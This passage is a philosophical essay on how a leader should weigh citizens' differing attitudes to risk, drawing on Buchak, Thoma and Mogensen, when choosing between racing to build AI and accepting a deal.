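Unlike the people in the three-group nation, real citizens have different attitudes to risk, and a leader knows few of those attitudes. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reviews what philosophers have said about choosing for others. In one example, a patient can either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble's average loss is 1.8 years, slightly less than the sure loss, but even a patient who values every year equally could reasonably refuse it. Thoma asks whether someone choosing for this patient may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to the patient's own.

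The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that we should defer to people's attitudes when we know them and otherwise choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. In Buchak's example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but not to arrive late because of repairs.

Buchak's theory replaces expected utility with a rule that can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities would. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of an improvement adds a quarter of that improvement instead of half.

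Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that a reasonable person could care about five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. At that limit, an even chance of winning gets a weight of one sixth. If *r* is a power of *p* and people have logarithmic utility, a leader choosing for them in the Forethought example should refuse an even split only if the chance of winning is above 97%, compared with 92% under expected utility. If utility is proportional to resources, the threshold rises from 50% to 76%.

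The cautious default therefore supports the deal most when diminishing returns support it least. But the default favours the option whose bad outcomes are less terrible, and that might not be the deal if the rival could use it to prepare a surprise attack.

Buchak cannot explain why we should be cautious by default: "I do not know why there is an asymmetry here". Someone who misses a great opportunity can also complain about the person who chose for them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports the philosopher Lisa Hecht's argument that we may gamble for others if doing so gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. If such a life took 8 units, a wage earner could reach it only if the nation raced and won, since the deal provides 5 units and victory provides 9.

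Elected leaders might also claim that voters have authorised them to use their own judgement. Buchak accepts that a smaller group can decide for a larger one that has agreed to let it, but points out that future people have not agreed. The claim is therefore much stronger for a policy that affects today's voters than for a race whose result could last for centuries.

Even when a leader knows citizens' attitudes toward risk, it is unclear how much deference those attitudes deserve. Suppose a leader races against the wishes of cautious citizens and wins. If caution was only their method of pursuing security and wealth, they now have what they wanted. If they valued safety from risk for its own sake, the leader deprived them of it by racing, despite the win. Thoma finds the case for deference strong when people value safety in itself, but doubtful when caution is only a method. If it is only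 a method, a leader who shared the citizens' goals and was honest about the odds might not betray them by being somewhat bolder than they are.

### One attitude for the total or one for each citizen

A leader who wants to defer to citizens' attitudes to risk could combine them into one collective attitude and apply it to the nation's total welfare. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends this, with extra weight for more cautious people. Or the leader could evaluate each option for each citizen, using that citizen's own attitude, and then add up the results. The two methods give the same answer when everyone follows expected utility and agrees on the odds. Andreas Mogensen shows in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) that they can differ when people are cautious in Buchak's sense.

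In Mogensen's example, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive amounts of money that depend on its number. Suppose each gets 1 unit of welfare from $1 million and 2 units from $5 million, and has the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E, Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 | 0.990 |
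| Plan E, Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.012 |
| Plan F, Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Plan F, Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.020 |

Both people prefer plan F. Yet whichever ticket is drawn, the two plans produce the same pair of fortunes and can differ only in who gets which. A leader who looks only at total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the plans, however cautious the collective attitude is. If plan E paid each person one extra dollar, that leader would choose it against both people's wishes.

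Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires first valuing the options for each person. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Jacob Nebel finds that Buchak's argument for giving extra weight to the interests of worse-off people similarly conflicts with unanimous preferences.

Valuing the options for each person works only for people who will exist whatever happens, and an AI race could change who is born. On Mogensen's view, someone who will exist only if the country wins has no level of welfare if it loses, so we cannot calculate what the race is worth to them. The demand to respect attitudes to risk still applies to the people a leader governs now, but it may therefore have little bearing on effects in the distant future, where Buchak's default would otherwise matter most.

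### A choice that a leader makes only once

A leader might reply that governments should be less cautious than individuals because they decide for so many people. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) gives the best argument for this, although it concerns machines such as self-driving cars. Thoma asks whether such a machine should act as a proxy for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines.

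In one example, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Someone who faces this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But a regulator who sets the rule for 100 independent emergencies knows that always choosing the gamble will save 150 people on average, and that the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. The regulator should be neutral about risk, because choosing the certain rescue every time would almost certainly save fewer people.

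Like the regulator, a national leader decides for many people, but Thoma's argument depends on having many independent gambles, not many people. If a country of 300 million loses the AI race, all its citizens lose together, and there are no other races to make up for the defeat. Buchak notes that differences in risk attitude matter most in one-time gambles like this, with very unequal outcomes. Thoma's argument gives a government good reason to be risk-neutral when it funds hundreds of separate research projects, but not when it chooses between the race and the deal.

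When people face separate gambles, a government can also respect their different attitudes to risk by letting each person choose. Thoma, for example, considers letting users of self-driving cars set how cautiously their cars drive. But a country must either race or take the deal as a whole, so its government cannot match that choice to each citizen's attitude.
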